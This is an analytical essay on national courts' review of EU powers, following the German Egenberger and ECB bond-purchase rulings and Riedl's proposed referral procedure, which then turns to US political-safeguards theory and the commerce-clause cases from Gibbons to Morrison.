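Vera Egenberger applied for a job with the Diakonie, the Protestant churches' welfare organisation, in 2012. The job description required church membership, which she did not have (Siebold 2025, *Holy Orders or Higher Law*). She sued for discrimination. German courts had traditionally let churches decide which posts needed a believer, checking only that the church's account was plausible. In 2018 the EU Court held that judges must be able to review whether the nature of the job requires membership. The Federal Labour Court then awarded Egenberger compensation, and the Diakonie asked the constitutional court to disregard the EU ruling as ultra vires.

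The constitutional court decided the case on 29 September 2025. Mattias Wendel and Sarah Geiger explain in *Egenberger* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the court examined the EU Court's reading of the treaties and the equality directive in detail and found it at least defensible. The EU Court had treated the status of churches under the treaty as an interest to weigh against others rather than an exemption from EU employment law, and the German judges accepted this. They also found that the directive leaves member states some discretion, which the Labour Court had failed to use in the church's favour. They therefore quashed its judgment and sent the case back.

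The Diakonie won the case even though it lost its argument about the Union's powers. German courts must now ask whether there is an objective, direct link between the job and the required membership. They then balance the two sides' interests. The more a post matters to the church's religious identity, the more weight its demand for membership carries, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025) explains. Courts must still decide case by case where the boundary lies. In March 2026, in another case from Germany, the EU Court ruled that a Catholic association may not dismiss an employee solely because she has left the Church, as Agence Europe's *A Catholic association cannot dismiss an employee solely because she has left* reports.

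The Diakonie is a legal entity and has no vote, so it could not rely on the voter's right that had supported the doctrine since Maastricht. According to Wendel and Geiger, the court instead based its review in this case mainly on conferral and the rule of law. The power of review therefore depends less on the argument about voters, the more attractive of its two justifications, and more on the disputed claim that whoever grants a power may police it.

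Wendel and Geiger approve of the result but not the method. The German court applied European standards to an interpretation of EU law, yet every scholarly work it used to decide whether the interpretation was defensible was in German. The EU's Court of Justice, which has a judge from each member state, is better placed to know what lawyers across the Union would find defensible. This objection applies to any single national court that settles such disputes, however careful it is.

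### Whether the doctrine has shrunk

In *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Heiko Sauer, a public lawyer in Bonn, welcomed the Egenberger decision as a consistent turn towards more EU-friendly case law. He wrote of a "salutary deflation" of ultra vires review, which he thought was returning to its proper role as a last resort that the court would hardly ever need. Alex Graser's *The Dilemma of the Presumptuous Watchdog*, which surveys half a century of the case law, likewise describes the court's part in European integration as "presumably fading".

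In *No Elegy for Ultra Vires* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Riedl replies to Sauer that the German judges accepted the EU ruling because it passed their review, and that a worse-reasoned ruling would have failed. He thinks a quiet period shows only that no serious breach has come up, and that further disputes are likely because the Union tends to acquire powers in crises. He wants the review to follow a settled procedure so that courts can disagree without a crisis.

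Sauer and Riedl disagree less about the decision than about what to expect next. The recent record supports Sauer, since Egenberger and the pandemic cases both ended without a clash. But Riedl is right that the court gave up none of its power, and the pandemic cases failed because they were inadequately argued, so they show little about how the judges would treat a well-argued complaint. Wendel and Geiger complicate both views by pointing out that in Egenberger the court also asked, unexpectedly, whether EU law protects religious self-determination as well as the German constitution requires. The court had long presumed that EU protection of basic rights was good enough overall, but it now makes the comparison right by right. Because it can object to EU rulings on this ground, it may have less need to call them ultra vires.

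### Riedl's count of national courts

Riedl's case for a settled procedure depends on showing that Germany is not the only member state whose courts review whether the EU has exceeded its powers (ultra vires review). In his 2025 survey, he finds explicit review of this kind in the case law of six member states: Denmark, Germany, the Czech Republic, France, Poland and Hungary. He finds some recognition of the idea in Belgium, Estonia, Italy and Latvia, and at least a doctrinal basis for it in Croatia, Lithuania, Greece, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. By his count, eighteen states explicitly reject the absolute primacy of EU law over national law, including their constitutions. He writes that lawyers generally assume absolute primacy only in the Netherlands and Cyprus.

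In only four of the six states has an independent court clearly claimed the power. The other two are France, whose courts use a different test, and Hungary, which Riedl counts even though he calls its 2016 judgment a political gesture by a captured court. Poland is among the four because of what its Tribunal held while it was independent, and its 2021 ruling adds nothing to that.

The figure of eighteen is more reliable but supports a weaker conclusion. Riedl does not list the eighteen, and his three groups add up to sixteen. Some of the evidence of explicit rejection is also thin. Croatia's court, for example, has only made remarks that were not needed to decide a case. More importantly, a court can reject absolute primacy without claiming to police the Union's powers. Italy's court mainly protects fundamental rights and the core of its constitution, and could do so while leaving most questions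 of competence to the EU's Court of Justice.

Riedl needs the stronger conclusion because he argues that ultra vires review is already a general principle of EU law. To reach it, he relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the Union to respect its members' national identities, including their constitutional structures. He reasons that if democratic self-government is part of that identity, an act without democratic authority violates the identity and reviewing such acts protects it. The EU Court has shown some openness to national constitutional objections, notably in a 2017 case from Italy, but it has never accepted that Article 4(2) lets national courts overrule it.

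### A procedure in four stages

Riedl's procedure would bind national courts as well as the EU Court. A constitutional court that suspects an EU act exceeds the powers granted must refer the question to the EU Court with a full statement of its reasons. The national court may reject the answer only for a serious failure of legal method, such as contradicting earlier case law, ignoring the text or the referring court's arguments, inventing law, or barely reviewing the act. The rejection must also not be an abuse. Signs of abuse include a government directing the judges, or a ruling so vague that nobody can tell which EU acts it affects.

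Riedl is inconsistent about what kind of breach the opening stage requires. He first says that EU law does not require the breach to be obvious or grave, but in his summary he asks for a "manifest breach". By January 2026 he was asking for a structural departure from the integration programme rather than a simple legal error. The stricter versions would screen out more disputes before they reached Luxembourg. The looser version suits the reference procedure better, because a court with honest doubts should be able to ask before it is sure.

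The harder problem is who applies the last two stages. National courts would judge whether the EU Court's method had failed, and some of Riedl's examples show how much judges can disagree about that. He treats *Mangold* as a plain case of arbitrary lawmaking, but the German court let it stand. The EU Court could then check a national refusal for abuse or arbitrariness. A captured court would deny that it was captured, and an independent one would have to let the EU Court review its good faith. The procedure would still be useful, because it makes each side answer the other's reasons and would have disqualified the Polish ruling of 2021 on several grounds. But it does not settle who has the last word when both sides have followed it properly.

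### Twenty-seven versions of the law

The most persistent objection to letting courts in twenty-seven member states decide the limits of EU powers is that EU law must apply uniformly. The EU Court raised this objection again in 2021, in a case about corruption trials in Romania. According to tagesschau's *EU-Recht steht über nationaler Verfassung*, the court told ordinary Romanian judges not to follow their constitutional court where doing so risked letting serious fraud go systematically unpunished.

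Riedl replies that a finding of ultra vires makes an EU act inapplicable in one country but leaves it in force in the rest of the Union, and he expects such findings to be rare. He also thinks that states will hand over more powers if they trust the limits to hold, which is plausible, though he offers no evidence for it. He answers the argument that member states must be equal before EU law by saying that this equality cannot apply to an act outside EU law. He is assuming that the national court is right about where the limits lie, just as the EU Court assumes in its argument that the national court is wrong.

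Riedl accepts that two constitutional courts might properly reach opposite results about the same EU act. Courts have already come close to this over the principle against age discrimination, which the German court tolerated in Honeywell and the Danish court refused to apply in Ajos. The practical damage was small, because a Danish employer's severance bill has little effect on workers in Germany. Different rules on who may work for a church could likewise coexist.

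Other laws cannot vary in this way. Madison told Everett that if one state did not enforce an import duty, the duty would fail in the others too, because goods would enter through that state's ports. The EU's customs border and monetary policy have the same weakness. If the Bundesbank, the ECB's largest shareholder, stopped buying bonds under a joint programme, the programme would change for every country that uses the euro. Riedl's assurance that refusal has only local effects is therefore weakest for central banking, where the German court first carried out its threat.

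## The German ruling against the European Central Bank in 2020

The German court carried out its threat in a case about the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area began buying government bonds in March 2015. By 8 November 2019 they had bought about €2,088 billion of securities under the programme, out of €2,558 billion under all the ECB's asset purchase schemes, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020). The national central banks made nine tenths of the purchases, and each bought the bonds of its own country's public bodies. They divided their purchases in proportion to their shares in the ECB's capital, which gave the Bundesbank about a quarter.

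The ECB wanted to raise inflation to just below 2 per cent. In December 2014, prices in the euro area were 0.2 per cent lower than a year before, and the ECB's interest rates were already about as low as it thought they could go. Buying bonds was another way to raise inflation. When central banks buy bonds on this scale, bond prices rise and returns fall. The banks and investors who sold the bonds have cash to lend or invest elsewhere, so credit becomes cheaper, firms and households spend more, and prices should start to rise.

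The policy affects more than inflation. Governments can borrow more cheaply, savers and pension funds earn less, house prices tend to rise, and companies that would have failed at normal interest rates stay in business. A finance minister might pursue some of these effects for their own sake, and would call that economic policy.

The treaties give the Union exclusive competence over monetary policy in the euro countries but leave economic policy mostly to the member states, whose policies the Union only coordinates. A bond purchase is therefore ultra vires, or beyond the Union's powers, if it counts as economic rather than monetary policy. The classification also determines who answers for the decision, because ministers can lose their jobs over economic policy, whereas the treaties forbid governments to instruct the ECB.

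A separate treaty rule bans monetary financing, which means central banks lending to governments. The ECB tried to respect the rule by buying bonds only from investors who already held them.

### The complaints and the Weiss judgment

Four groups of Germans brought constitutional complaints. The complainants named in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018) include Peter Gauweiler, a conservative Bavarian politician, and Bernd Lucke, an economist who had helped found Alternative for Germany and later left it. More than 1,700 people joined Lucke's complaint. The complainants argued that the German government and the Bundestag, by letting the ECB exceed its powers, had violated the voter's right that the German court had recognised in its Maastricht judgment.

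In July 2017 the German court paused the case and sent the EU Court five questions. Several were about monetary financing. Others were about whether the programme, which had by then reached €1,535 billion, was economic policy because it made borrowing so much cheaper for governments. The German judges suggested that the economic effects could not count as side effects if the ECB had foreseen and accepted them and they weighed at least as much as the monetary aim.

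The EU Court rejected this test in *Weiss* on 11 December 2018. It classified the programme by its aim and its means. The aim was stable prices, and the ECB's statute expressly allows it to buy and sell securities. The foreseeable economic effects made no difference, because a central bank cannot influence inflation without affecting the wider economy. A bank that had to avoid every foreseeable effect could not do its job, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018) explains.

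The EU Court then asked whether the programme was proportionate, meaning that it helped to achieve its aim and went no further than necessary. Because monetary policy involves difficult forecasts, the Court gave the ECB broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors, of which it found none. The ECB had little room left to cut interest rates and was already buying private assets, and nothing suggested that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well. The Court added that the ECB had weighed the interests involved, but the Court itself discussed at length only the risk that central banks would lose money on the bonds.

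### The German court's argument

On 5 May 2020 the German court ruled, by seven votes to one, that both the ECB's decisions and part of the *Weiss* judgment were ultra vires. Its reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. German courts must accept the EU Court's interpretation of the treaties, even a doubtful one, unless it is objectively arbitrary. The German parliament's assent to the treaties does not cover arbitrary rulings.
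2. Monetary and economic policy overlap, and the EU Court gives the ECB broad discretion, so the proportionality review has to keep the ECB within its powers.
3. The review can do this only if it weighs the programme's economic effects against its monetary aim.
4. The EU Court disregarded those effects, so its review set no real limit.
5. Its finding that the programme was proportionate was therefore arbitrary and did not bind anyone in Germany.
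6. The German court had to review the programme itself. It found no sign that the ECB had weighed the economic effects, and concluded that the ECB had exceeded its powers.

The demand for strict review rests mainly on the ECB's independence. Voters cannot remove central bankers, so the German judges thought that courts should at least hold the bank to the limits of its mandate. They argued that independence protects how the bank uses its powers but does not let it decide how far those powers extend. If judges accept whatever aim the bank declares, it can bring almost any bond purchase within its mandate by calling the aim monetary. The Federal Constitutional Court accused the EU Court of having in this way given the ECB a limited competence to decide on its own competences, known as Kompetenz-Kompetenz.

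The German judges also argued that the EU Court was inconsistent, because in cases on discrimination and state subsidies it considers a measure's practical effects as well as its purpose. They cited its 2018 *Egenberger* judgment, on a German church's hiring rules, which had held that judicial review would be pointless if the organisation under review could settle any doubts itself. By the same reasoning, they saw no reason to trust the ECB's account of its own powers. This is the best passage in the ruling, because it holds the EU Court to its own principle.

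The claim that the EU Court disregarded the economic effects is less accurate. In *Weiss*, the Court acknowledged that the programme affected commercial banks and the cost of government borrowing, and explained why that did not turn it into economic policy. It also noted that, according to the published accounts of its meetings, the ECB had considered side effects, including the effect on national budgets. The German judges quoted that passage at length but then ignored it in their reasoning. They could fairly have said that the EU Court mentioned the effects but gave them almost no weight. That is a serious criticism, but it is harder to justify calling the judgment "arbitrary" on that basis.

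### What the court did not decide

*ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court's own summary of its ruling, describes a much narrower decision than a declaration that the ECB's bond purchases were illegal. The court found no breach of the ban on monetary financing. It had considerable concerns about how the EU Court had handled that issue but accepted its answer, partly because the central banks could buy no more than a third of any government bond issue and had to divide their purchases among countries by a fixed formula. It also found no threat to the Bundestag's control of the German budget, since the Bundesbank did not have to share losses on other countries' government bonds.

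The court said it could not tell whether the programme was disproportionate until the ECB explained how it had weighed the monetary benefits against the economic costs. The ECB's decision establishing the programme called it "a proportionate measure", but the reasons it gave concerned low inflation and the lack of other tools. The judges wanted to know how the bank had assessed the effects on savers, tenants, property owners and insurance policies, and the risk that the central banks would find it hard to stop buying bonds once governments depended on the purchases.

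The German court has no authority over the ECB, so it addressed German institutions. The government and the Bundestag had to press the ECB to carry out a proportionality assessment. After a transitional period of at most three months, the Bundesbank could no longer take part in the programme unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing, with comprehensible reasons, that the programme's economic effects were not disproportionate to its monetary aims. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have to sell the bonds it already held, though it could do so gradually and in coordination with the other central banks.

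If the three months had run out without a settlement, EU law would still have obliged the Bundesbank to follow the ECB's instructions, while the German constitution, as the court read it, would have forbidden it to. Bündnis Bürgerwille, a campaign group that welcomed the ruling, expected the ECB to have trouble meeting the condition. It argued in *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)* that the ECB could no longer decide for itself whether its reasons were good enough, because it had to convince the German government and the Bundestag.

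### Whether the ruling meets its own test

Most academic lawyers who commented in the first months criticized the ruling. *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* (2020), an article in the German Law Journal, collects the early reactions and makes the most detailed case against the court's reasoning. It accepts, however, that a national court may declare an EU act non-binding in exceptional cases.

Its main objection is that the German court used proportionality to decide whether the Union had a power at all. The Treaty on European Union says that conferral governs the limits of the Union's competences and that proportionality governs their use. A court should therefore ask first whether the Union has a power and then whether it has used that power proportionately. If the ECB bought so many bonds that it wrecked a country's pension system for a tiny gain in inflation, it would have conducted monetary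 policy very badly and perhaps unlawfully, but it would still have been conducting monetary policy. On the German court's approach, the purchases would become economic policy once the harm outweighed the benefit, so the boundary between the Union's powers and those of its members would shift as economic forecasts changed.

The article adds that the German court had rejected this reasoning in an earlier case about the division of powers between the German federation and its states. There it held that proportionality protects individuals against the state and cannot be used to divide competences between governments. The court may have had good reasons to take a different view of the EU, where the limits on the ECB are unusually vague, but its own earlier use of the same method makes it difficult to call the other court's method untenable.

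The ruling's defenders can reply by appealing to the purpose of the rule rather than its wording. Powers can grow in small steps that each look like a reasonable use of an existing power. A court that checks only the declared aim will never notice this growth, but one that must also weigh the effects might. *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* reports that some supporters welcomed the ruling for this reason, while others saw it as an overdue response to decades in which the EU Court had expanded the Union's powers at the members' expense. The article itself concedes that the review in *Weiss* could have been more thorough and that the EU Court offered no good way to identify measures whose monetary aim is only a pretext.

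That concession helps the German court less than it might seem, because the *Honeywell* test requires a manifest and structurally significant excess of competence, not just a weak judgment. Fifteen judges sat in *Weiss*, one of them German. Courts in several member states show similar restraint towards specialised bodies and leave officials more discretion than German courts usually do. The German court itself never subjected the Bundesbank to comparable review in the decades when the Bundesbank ran German monetary policy. A lawyer can think *Weiss* too deferential, as many do, without finding it incomprehensible.

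The requirement of a structural shift causes a further problem. The court said that the ECB could fix the problem by giving an adequate explanation within three months. But an act outside the Union's powers should need a treaty amendment, which an explanation cannot supply. If an explanation was enough, the fault looks more like a failure to give reasons. The ruling's defenders can answer that without reasons no court could tell whether the ECB had stayed within its mandate, so the missing explanation allowed its powers to grow unchecked. This makes the remedy sensible, but it supports only a finding that the ECB had failed to show that it was acting within its powers, which is a smaller claim than the one the court made.

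The German court could say that it had consulted the EU Court first, as *Honeywell* required, because it had asked about the ECB's programme. But it had not asked about its new complaint, that the EU Court's judgment exceeded that court's mandate. It had also given little warning of how much would depend on proportionality. *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* points out that its first reference on bond purchases, in 2014, did not mention the principle, and that its 2017 reference discussed it in a single paragraph. Referring the case again would have taken some months and might have produced a better answer.

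The ruling's language was harsh partly for technical reasons. Peter Huber, the judge who prepared it, said afterwards that friendlier wording would not have met the criteria for an ultra vires finding. His critics took this as an admission that the majority had settled on the result first. Under the test, a court may disobey another court only if that court has been arbitrary, so it must make that accusation whenever it wants to disobey. A rule meant to make conflicts rare therefore also makes them more bitter. Huber also said that the judges had found the answer in *Weiss* rather brusque, given the thought they had put into their questions.

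Other critics looked at whose interests the German court wanted the ECB to weigh. The bond programme applied throughout the euro area, but the judges mostly listed its costs, including low returns on savings, a common complaint in Germany. They did not mention Italian workers who kept their jobs because credit was cheap, or couples who could afford a mortgage for the first time. In Just Money's *Policy Spotlight*, one critic wrote that the ruling "cloaks German hegemony in the mantle of democracy". That accusation is too strong, since the court asked for an assessment without dictating its result. But the critics identified a real problem, because the German court is responsible only for the rights of German voters.

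Many also feared that governments hostile to judicial independence would use the ruling as a precedent. Poland's Tribunal made a much broader claim the following year, but its quarrel with the EU institutions had begun well before 2020, and it had enough motives of its own for making the claim. The German ruling probably made the Polish position easier to present as normal. That is a drawback, but a court cannot give up every legal argument that someone might abuse.

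### How the conflict ended

The EU Court responded within days with a press release, the first it had issued about a national court's decision, and its president made clear that he considered *Weiss* still valid. The ECB was more accommodating. Its Governing Council discussed the programme's benefits and drawbacks again in early June 2020 and published the main points of its assessment. At the end of the month it allowed the Bundesbank to pass seven documents, some confidential, to the German government and the Bundestag. This route let the ECB cooperate with German politicians without accepting that it had to answer to a German court.

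The Bundestag read the documents and concluded that the ECB had met the requirements. The finance ministry and the Bundesbank agreed, and the Bundesbank went on buying bonds. Bündnis Bürgerwille had been right that the ECB needed to convince the German institutions, but this proved easy to do. None of them wanted the Bundesbank to leave the programme, which would have unsettled the euro in the middle of a pandemic.

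The complainants had not been allowed to see the confidential papers, and in August 2020 some of them asked the German court to enforce its ruling. The court refused in an order of 29 April 2021. It held that they were asking for more than the 2020 judgment had decided, because that judgment had not dealt with the ECB's later assessment. It added that the government and the Bundestag had in any case examined the assessment and had considerable latitude in judging it.

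This order is hard to reconcile with the ruling it declined to enforce. In 2020 the German court had condemned the EU Court for taking the ECB's word, but a year later it accepted the assessment of German politicians who had done the same. The difference is defensible, since the Bundestag is elected and the court had been concerned about the lack of democratic control. Yet the judges had also said that effective judicial review required documents showing how the ECB had balanced the effects, and once those documents existed, no court examined whether the balance was right.

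The European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Germany in June 2021, the first step towards taking it to court. It closed the procedure in December, after the German government had made three commitments. Germany affirmed the primacy of EU law. It recognised the EU Court's decisions as final and binding, and accepted that only that court could review the legality of EU acts, which could not be challenged through constitutional complaints in German courts. It also promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding.

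The last promise is weaker than it sounds, because a German government cannot tell the constitutional court how to decide. The second contradicts what that court has held since 1993. The judges have not changed their position, and they were still examining ultra vires complaints in *Egenberger* in 2025. By closing the procedure, the Commission also gave up the chance of a judgment on the German ruling. The EU Court rejected the claim behind that ruling only four years later, in the Polish case, where it faced an easier opponent. Some jurists had instead responded to the affair by proposing a new court made up of EU and national judges.

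Each side made a limited concession. The ECB explained itself more fully but kept its programme and never conceded that it had exceeded its powers. The German court obtained the explanation and kept its doctrine, but did not insist on judging the explanation itself. The German government did enough to satisfy the court, then told Brussels that the court lacked the power it had claimed. *Weiss* remained good law for the EU Court. Its section on proportionality remained formally non-binding in Germany, but this had no practical effect on bond purchases.

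Nobody in Germany had the legal power to overrule the constitutional court's decision of May 2020. But the court could not buy or sell bonds or make the ECB adopt a decision, so it depended on the government, the Bundestag and the Bundesbank. Because compliance with its order depended on whether the ECB's reasons were good enough, those institutions decided when it had been obeyed. A clearer order would have left them less room but risked open defiance or a crisis over the euro, and the judges may well have preferred an order that others could find a way to satisfy. The EU Court depends on others in much the same way, since *Weiss* could take effect in Germany only if German institutions acted on it. They did, though the constitutional court had told them that they were not bound to. In practice, the members of the Bundestag decided whether the ECB had stayed within its powers, partly on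 the basis of papers that the public could not read.

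## Elected politics draws the line, and the American commerce power

The Bundestag settled the bond dispute mainly because nobody else was able or willing to. Some American constitutional lawyers would give elected politicians that job from the start. Their theory, known as the political safeguards of federalism, holds that courts should mostly leave the boundary between federal and state power to Congress and the voters, because the way Americans elect their federal government already protects the states. The theory's longest test has been the commerce power, Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states, which supports most federal economic law.

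### Why judges might leave the boundary alone

Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, set out the theory in 1954. He pointed out that Americans choose their federal government state by state. Every state has two senators, whatever its size, and presidential candidates compete for the votes of states. Wechsler thought that politicians elected this way would hesitate to take over powers the states wanted to keep, so judges would rarely need to stop them.

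In 1980 Jesse Choper argued that the Supreme Court should decline to hear claims that Congress had invaded the states' powers. Judges use up some of their public standing whenever they strike down a popular law, and he thought they should save it for people who cannot protect themselves in politics, such as an unpopular religious minority. States have governors, legislatures and members of Congress to speak for them.

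Kramer (2000), in *Putting the Politics Back Into the Political Safeguards of Federalism*, agreed with Wechsler's conclusion but not with his explanation. The founders had expected state officials to rouse voters against a Congress that overreached. They did not foresee political parties, which soon ended the natural rivalry between state and national politicians. Kramer argued that parties came to protect the states in another way, by making state and federal officials depend on each other for political success. For example, a senator who needs a governor's help at the next election has a reason to listen to the governor.

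Supporters of the theory also doubt that judges have a usable test. A court can easily tell whether a defendant had a jury, but it is much harder to say when a local strike becomes a national problem. Two judges who disagree about that may simply disagree about policy, and if so, elected politicians have a better claim to decide.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in politics, because a later Congress can repeal a law that goes too far. If the Supreme Court wrongly denies Congress a power, the country must amend the Constitution or wait for the judges to change their minds, which took twenty-three years in the case of child labour.

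### Steamboats, child labour and coal

The Supreme Court first defined the commerce power in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824). New York had granted a monopoly on steamboat traffic in its waters. Aaron Ogden, who operated under the monopoly, sued Thomas Gibbons, whose boats ran from New Jersey under a federal licence. Chief Justice Marshall held that commerce included navigation as well as buying and selling, and that Congress could regulate any commerce that concerned more than one state. The states kept only commerce that stayed within their borders and did not affect other states. The federal licence therefore overrode the state monopoly. Marshall relied mainly on elections to stop Congress from abusing the power, so the idea of political safeguards is much older than Wechsler's article.

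Congress made little use of the power until 1887, when it began to regulate the railways. Judges then tried to limit it by classifying manufacturing, mining and farming as production, which came before commerce and belonged to the states. In 1895 they used this reasoning to hold that federal antitrust law did not cover a combination that controlled some 98 per cent of American sugar refining, as Justice Anthony Kennedy recalled in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995).

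In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in the products of factories that employed children under fourteen. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, sued to keep their jobs. The law applied only to shipping goods across state lines, which is commerce on almost any definition. But in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) the Court struck it down five to four. The majority held that the goods themselves were harmless and that Congress was really trying to control how factories made them. Marshall had promised in *McCulloch* that the Court would police roughly this kind of pretext.

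After the ruling, no state could easily end child labour alone, because a state that banned it would lose business to states that allowed it. Congress tried taxing the employers instead, but the Court struck that down too. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. This failure does little to support the Court's ruling, because just over a quarter of the states can block an amendment, so it shows only that a determined minority objected. The Court overruled *Hammer* in 1941.

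*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a federal law on coal prices and on miners' wages and hours. James Carter sued his own company to stop it from complying. The Court held that mining was production and that working conditions in the mines affected interstate commerce only indirectly, however large the effect. A strike could halt coal deliveries to half the country and still count as a local matter, because it affected production first and trade only as a result. Several coal-mining states had asked the Court to uphold the law.

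This test lasted less than a year. The steel company Jones & Laughlin had dismissed union members at a Pennsylvania plant that used ore from other states and sold steel across the country. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin* (1937), the Court upheld the federal law that protected the workers' right to organise, again by five votes to four. The Court now asked whether a local activity had a close and substantial relation to interstate commerce, and accepted that this was a question of degree. Two months earlier President Franklin Roosevelt, recently re-elected by a landslide, had asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices. Historians disagree about how far the threat influenced the judges, but politics seems to have played some part in how the line was drawn.

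### Filburn's wheat

Roscoe Filburn kept cows and chickens on a small farm in Ohio and grew some winter wheat. He usually sold part of the crop, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour for his family and kept the rest as seed. A federal law of 1938 tried to keep wheat prices up by limiting how much farmers put on the market. According to the opinion in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), reproduced by FindLaw (2024), Filburn's allotment for 1941 was 11.1 acres with a normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre, or about 223 bushels. He sowed 23 acres, and the extra 11.9 acres produced 239 bushels. The penalty of 49 cents a bushel came to $117.11.

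Filburn argued that Congress could not regulate wheat that never left his farm. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that a farmer who grows his own wheat does not need to buy any, so home use lowers demand and depresses the price much as extra wheat on the market would. Filburn's 239 bushels were too few to affect the national price, but if 100,000 farmers did the same, demand would fall by 23.9 million bushels. Wheat used on the farms where it grew was also the least predictable part of consumption, varying by more than 20 per cent of average production. Farmers in the federal programme were getting about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents, and uncontrolled home use could have undermined the effort to keep prices up. Because the combined effect was substantial, Congress could regulate each farmer who contributed to it.

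One person's act may have almost no effect on interstate commerce, but judges multiply that effect by the number of people who might do the same and ask whether the total is substantial. The result depends heavily on how broadly Congress describes the group. Millions of households cook their own meals and look after their own children, and restaurants and nurseries would do more business if those households stopped. Without some further limit, Congress could regulate both activities.

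The reasoning was still sound for wheat. A state that restricted its own growers would have done little to raise the price, because farmers elsewhere could grow more, so the states could not solve the problem separately. But a large combined effect does not always mean that states need to act together. Poor teaching in thousands of schools may add up to a large national loss, even though each state could improve its own schools without waiting for the others.

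Jackson thought that Congress rather than the courts should settle conflicts between those who gain from regulation and those who lose from it. The wheat law had its own political safeguard, a referendum of the growers subject to the quota. If more than a third of those voting had opposed the quota, the government would have had to suspend it. In May 1941, 81 per cent voted in favour. But the people who would pay more for bread had no vote, so the result also depended on who counted as affected.

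### Garcia hands the question to Congress

For almost sixty years after 1937, the Court did not strike down any federal regulation of private conduct for exceeding the commerce power. It tried once to protect the states as employers, holding in 1976 that Congress could not require them to pay minimum wages and overtime in "areas of traditional governmental functions". Lower courts then had to work out which functions were traditional. They included licensing drivers and running a city airport, but not regulating traffic or air transport.

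*Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) concerned overtime pay for a city's public transport workers. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the 1976 rule by five votes to four. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had cast the fifth vote for that rule, wrote the opinion against it. He could find no principle that explained the lower courts' results, and he thought any similar test would invite unelected judges to choose among state policies. He wrote that the states' main protection was the structure of the federal government.

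Blackmun offered evidence that the political process protected the states. Federal grants to states and localities had risen from $7 billion to $96 billion in twenty-five years and paid for about a fifth of their spending. Congress had also exempted the states from several major laws, including those on antitrust and workplace safety. San Antonio's transport system had received more than $51 million in federal money between 1970 and 1980. Blackmun accepted that judges might step in if the political process failed, but he did not explain what would count as a failure.

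Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, replied that members of Congress come from the states but belong to the federal government once they take office. He wrote that the decision made federal politicians "the sole judges of the limits of their own power". Spencer Roane had made the same complaint about the Supreme Court in 1819. Powell added that staff and agencies write much federal law, and that voters can reach a city council more easily than a department in Washington.

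Powell was right that the grants prove little. They show that states are good at obtaining money, which often comes with federal conditions. The exemptions are better evidence, because they show Congress leaving the states alone. Congress also responded to the states within nine months of *Garcia* by allowing state and local governments to give workers time off instead of overtime pay, which eased the cost of the ruling without court action.

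### Lopez takes part of it back

Justice William Rehnquist predicted in *Garcia* that his side would win back a majority. Ten years later, as chief justice, he wrote the opinion in *Lopez*, another case from San Antonio. Alfonso Lopez had brought a handgun and five bullets to his high school. Texas dropped its own charges when federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law banning guns in school zones. A federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

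The government defended the law with an argument like the one in *Wickard*. It said that guns in schools lead to violence, which raises insurance costs across the country and discourages travel. Violence also disrupts teaching, so pupils become less productive workers. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these effects were not enough to bring the law within Congress's commerce power. It reasoned that if Congress could regulate anything that affected productivity, it could also write the school curriculum and the law of divorce. Rehnquist complained that Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the main dissent, could not name any activity that only the states could regulate.

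The majority held that Congress may add up the effects of economic activities, such as farming or lending, but that carrying a gun near a school is not an economic activity. It did not deny that gun violence has large economic costs. Rehnquist left an important exception, under which Congress could regulate a local activity that was an essential part of a larger economic scheme if leaving it out would undermine the scheme.

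Kennedy joined the majority with some hesitation, because earlier attempts to classify activities had gone badly. He accepted that politicians have the first duty to preserve the federal balance, but argued that nothing compels them to do so and that they can gain from neglecting it. The gun law supports his argument. More than forty states already had their own laws against guns at school, so the federal law filled no obvious gap. President George H. W. Bush signed it even though he complained that it overrode state laws.

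Kennedy also argued that voters need to know which government to blame when something goes wrong. If both regulate school safety, each can blame the other. This is an objection to the theory of political safeguards on its own terms, because elections can protect the boundary only while voters can see where it lies.

Jackson (2001) describes the Court's decisions of the 1990s as implicitly abandoning the premise of *Garcia*. The Court did not overrule *Garcia*, though, and Congress may still set overtime rules for city bus drivers. The judges instead took back the power to decide which private activities are close enough to interstate commerce for Congress to regulate. Congress soon recovered most of the authority it had lost. In 1996 it passed the school gun ban again, limited to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it. Since most guns have crossed a state line,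 the new limit made little practical difference.

*United States v. Morrison* (2000) showed that the limit did not depend on poor drafting or missing evidence. A 1994 law let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court, and a student used it to sue two fellow students who she said had raped her. Congress had collected extensive evidence, over four years of hearings, of what such violence cost employers and the health system. The Court struck down this part of the law, again by five to four, holding that Congress could not regulate non-economic violence solely because of its combined effect on interstate commerce.

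Thirty-six states had asked the Court to uphold the law and only one had opposed it, so the Court was protecting the states from something most of them wanted. The Court's defenders can answer that the division of power exists to benefit citizens as well as state governments, so the governments cannot waive it. That answer is coherent, but it requires judges to protect state autonomy even when few states have asked for it.

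### Medical cannabis and health insurance

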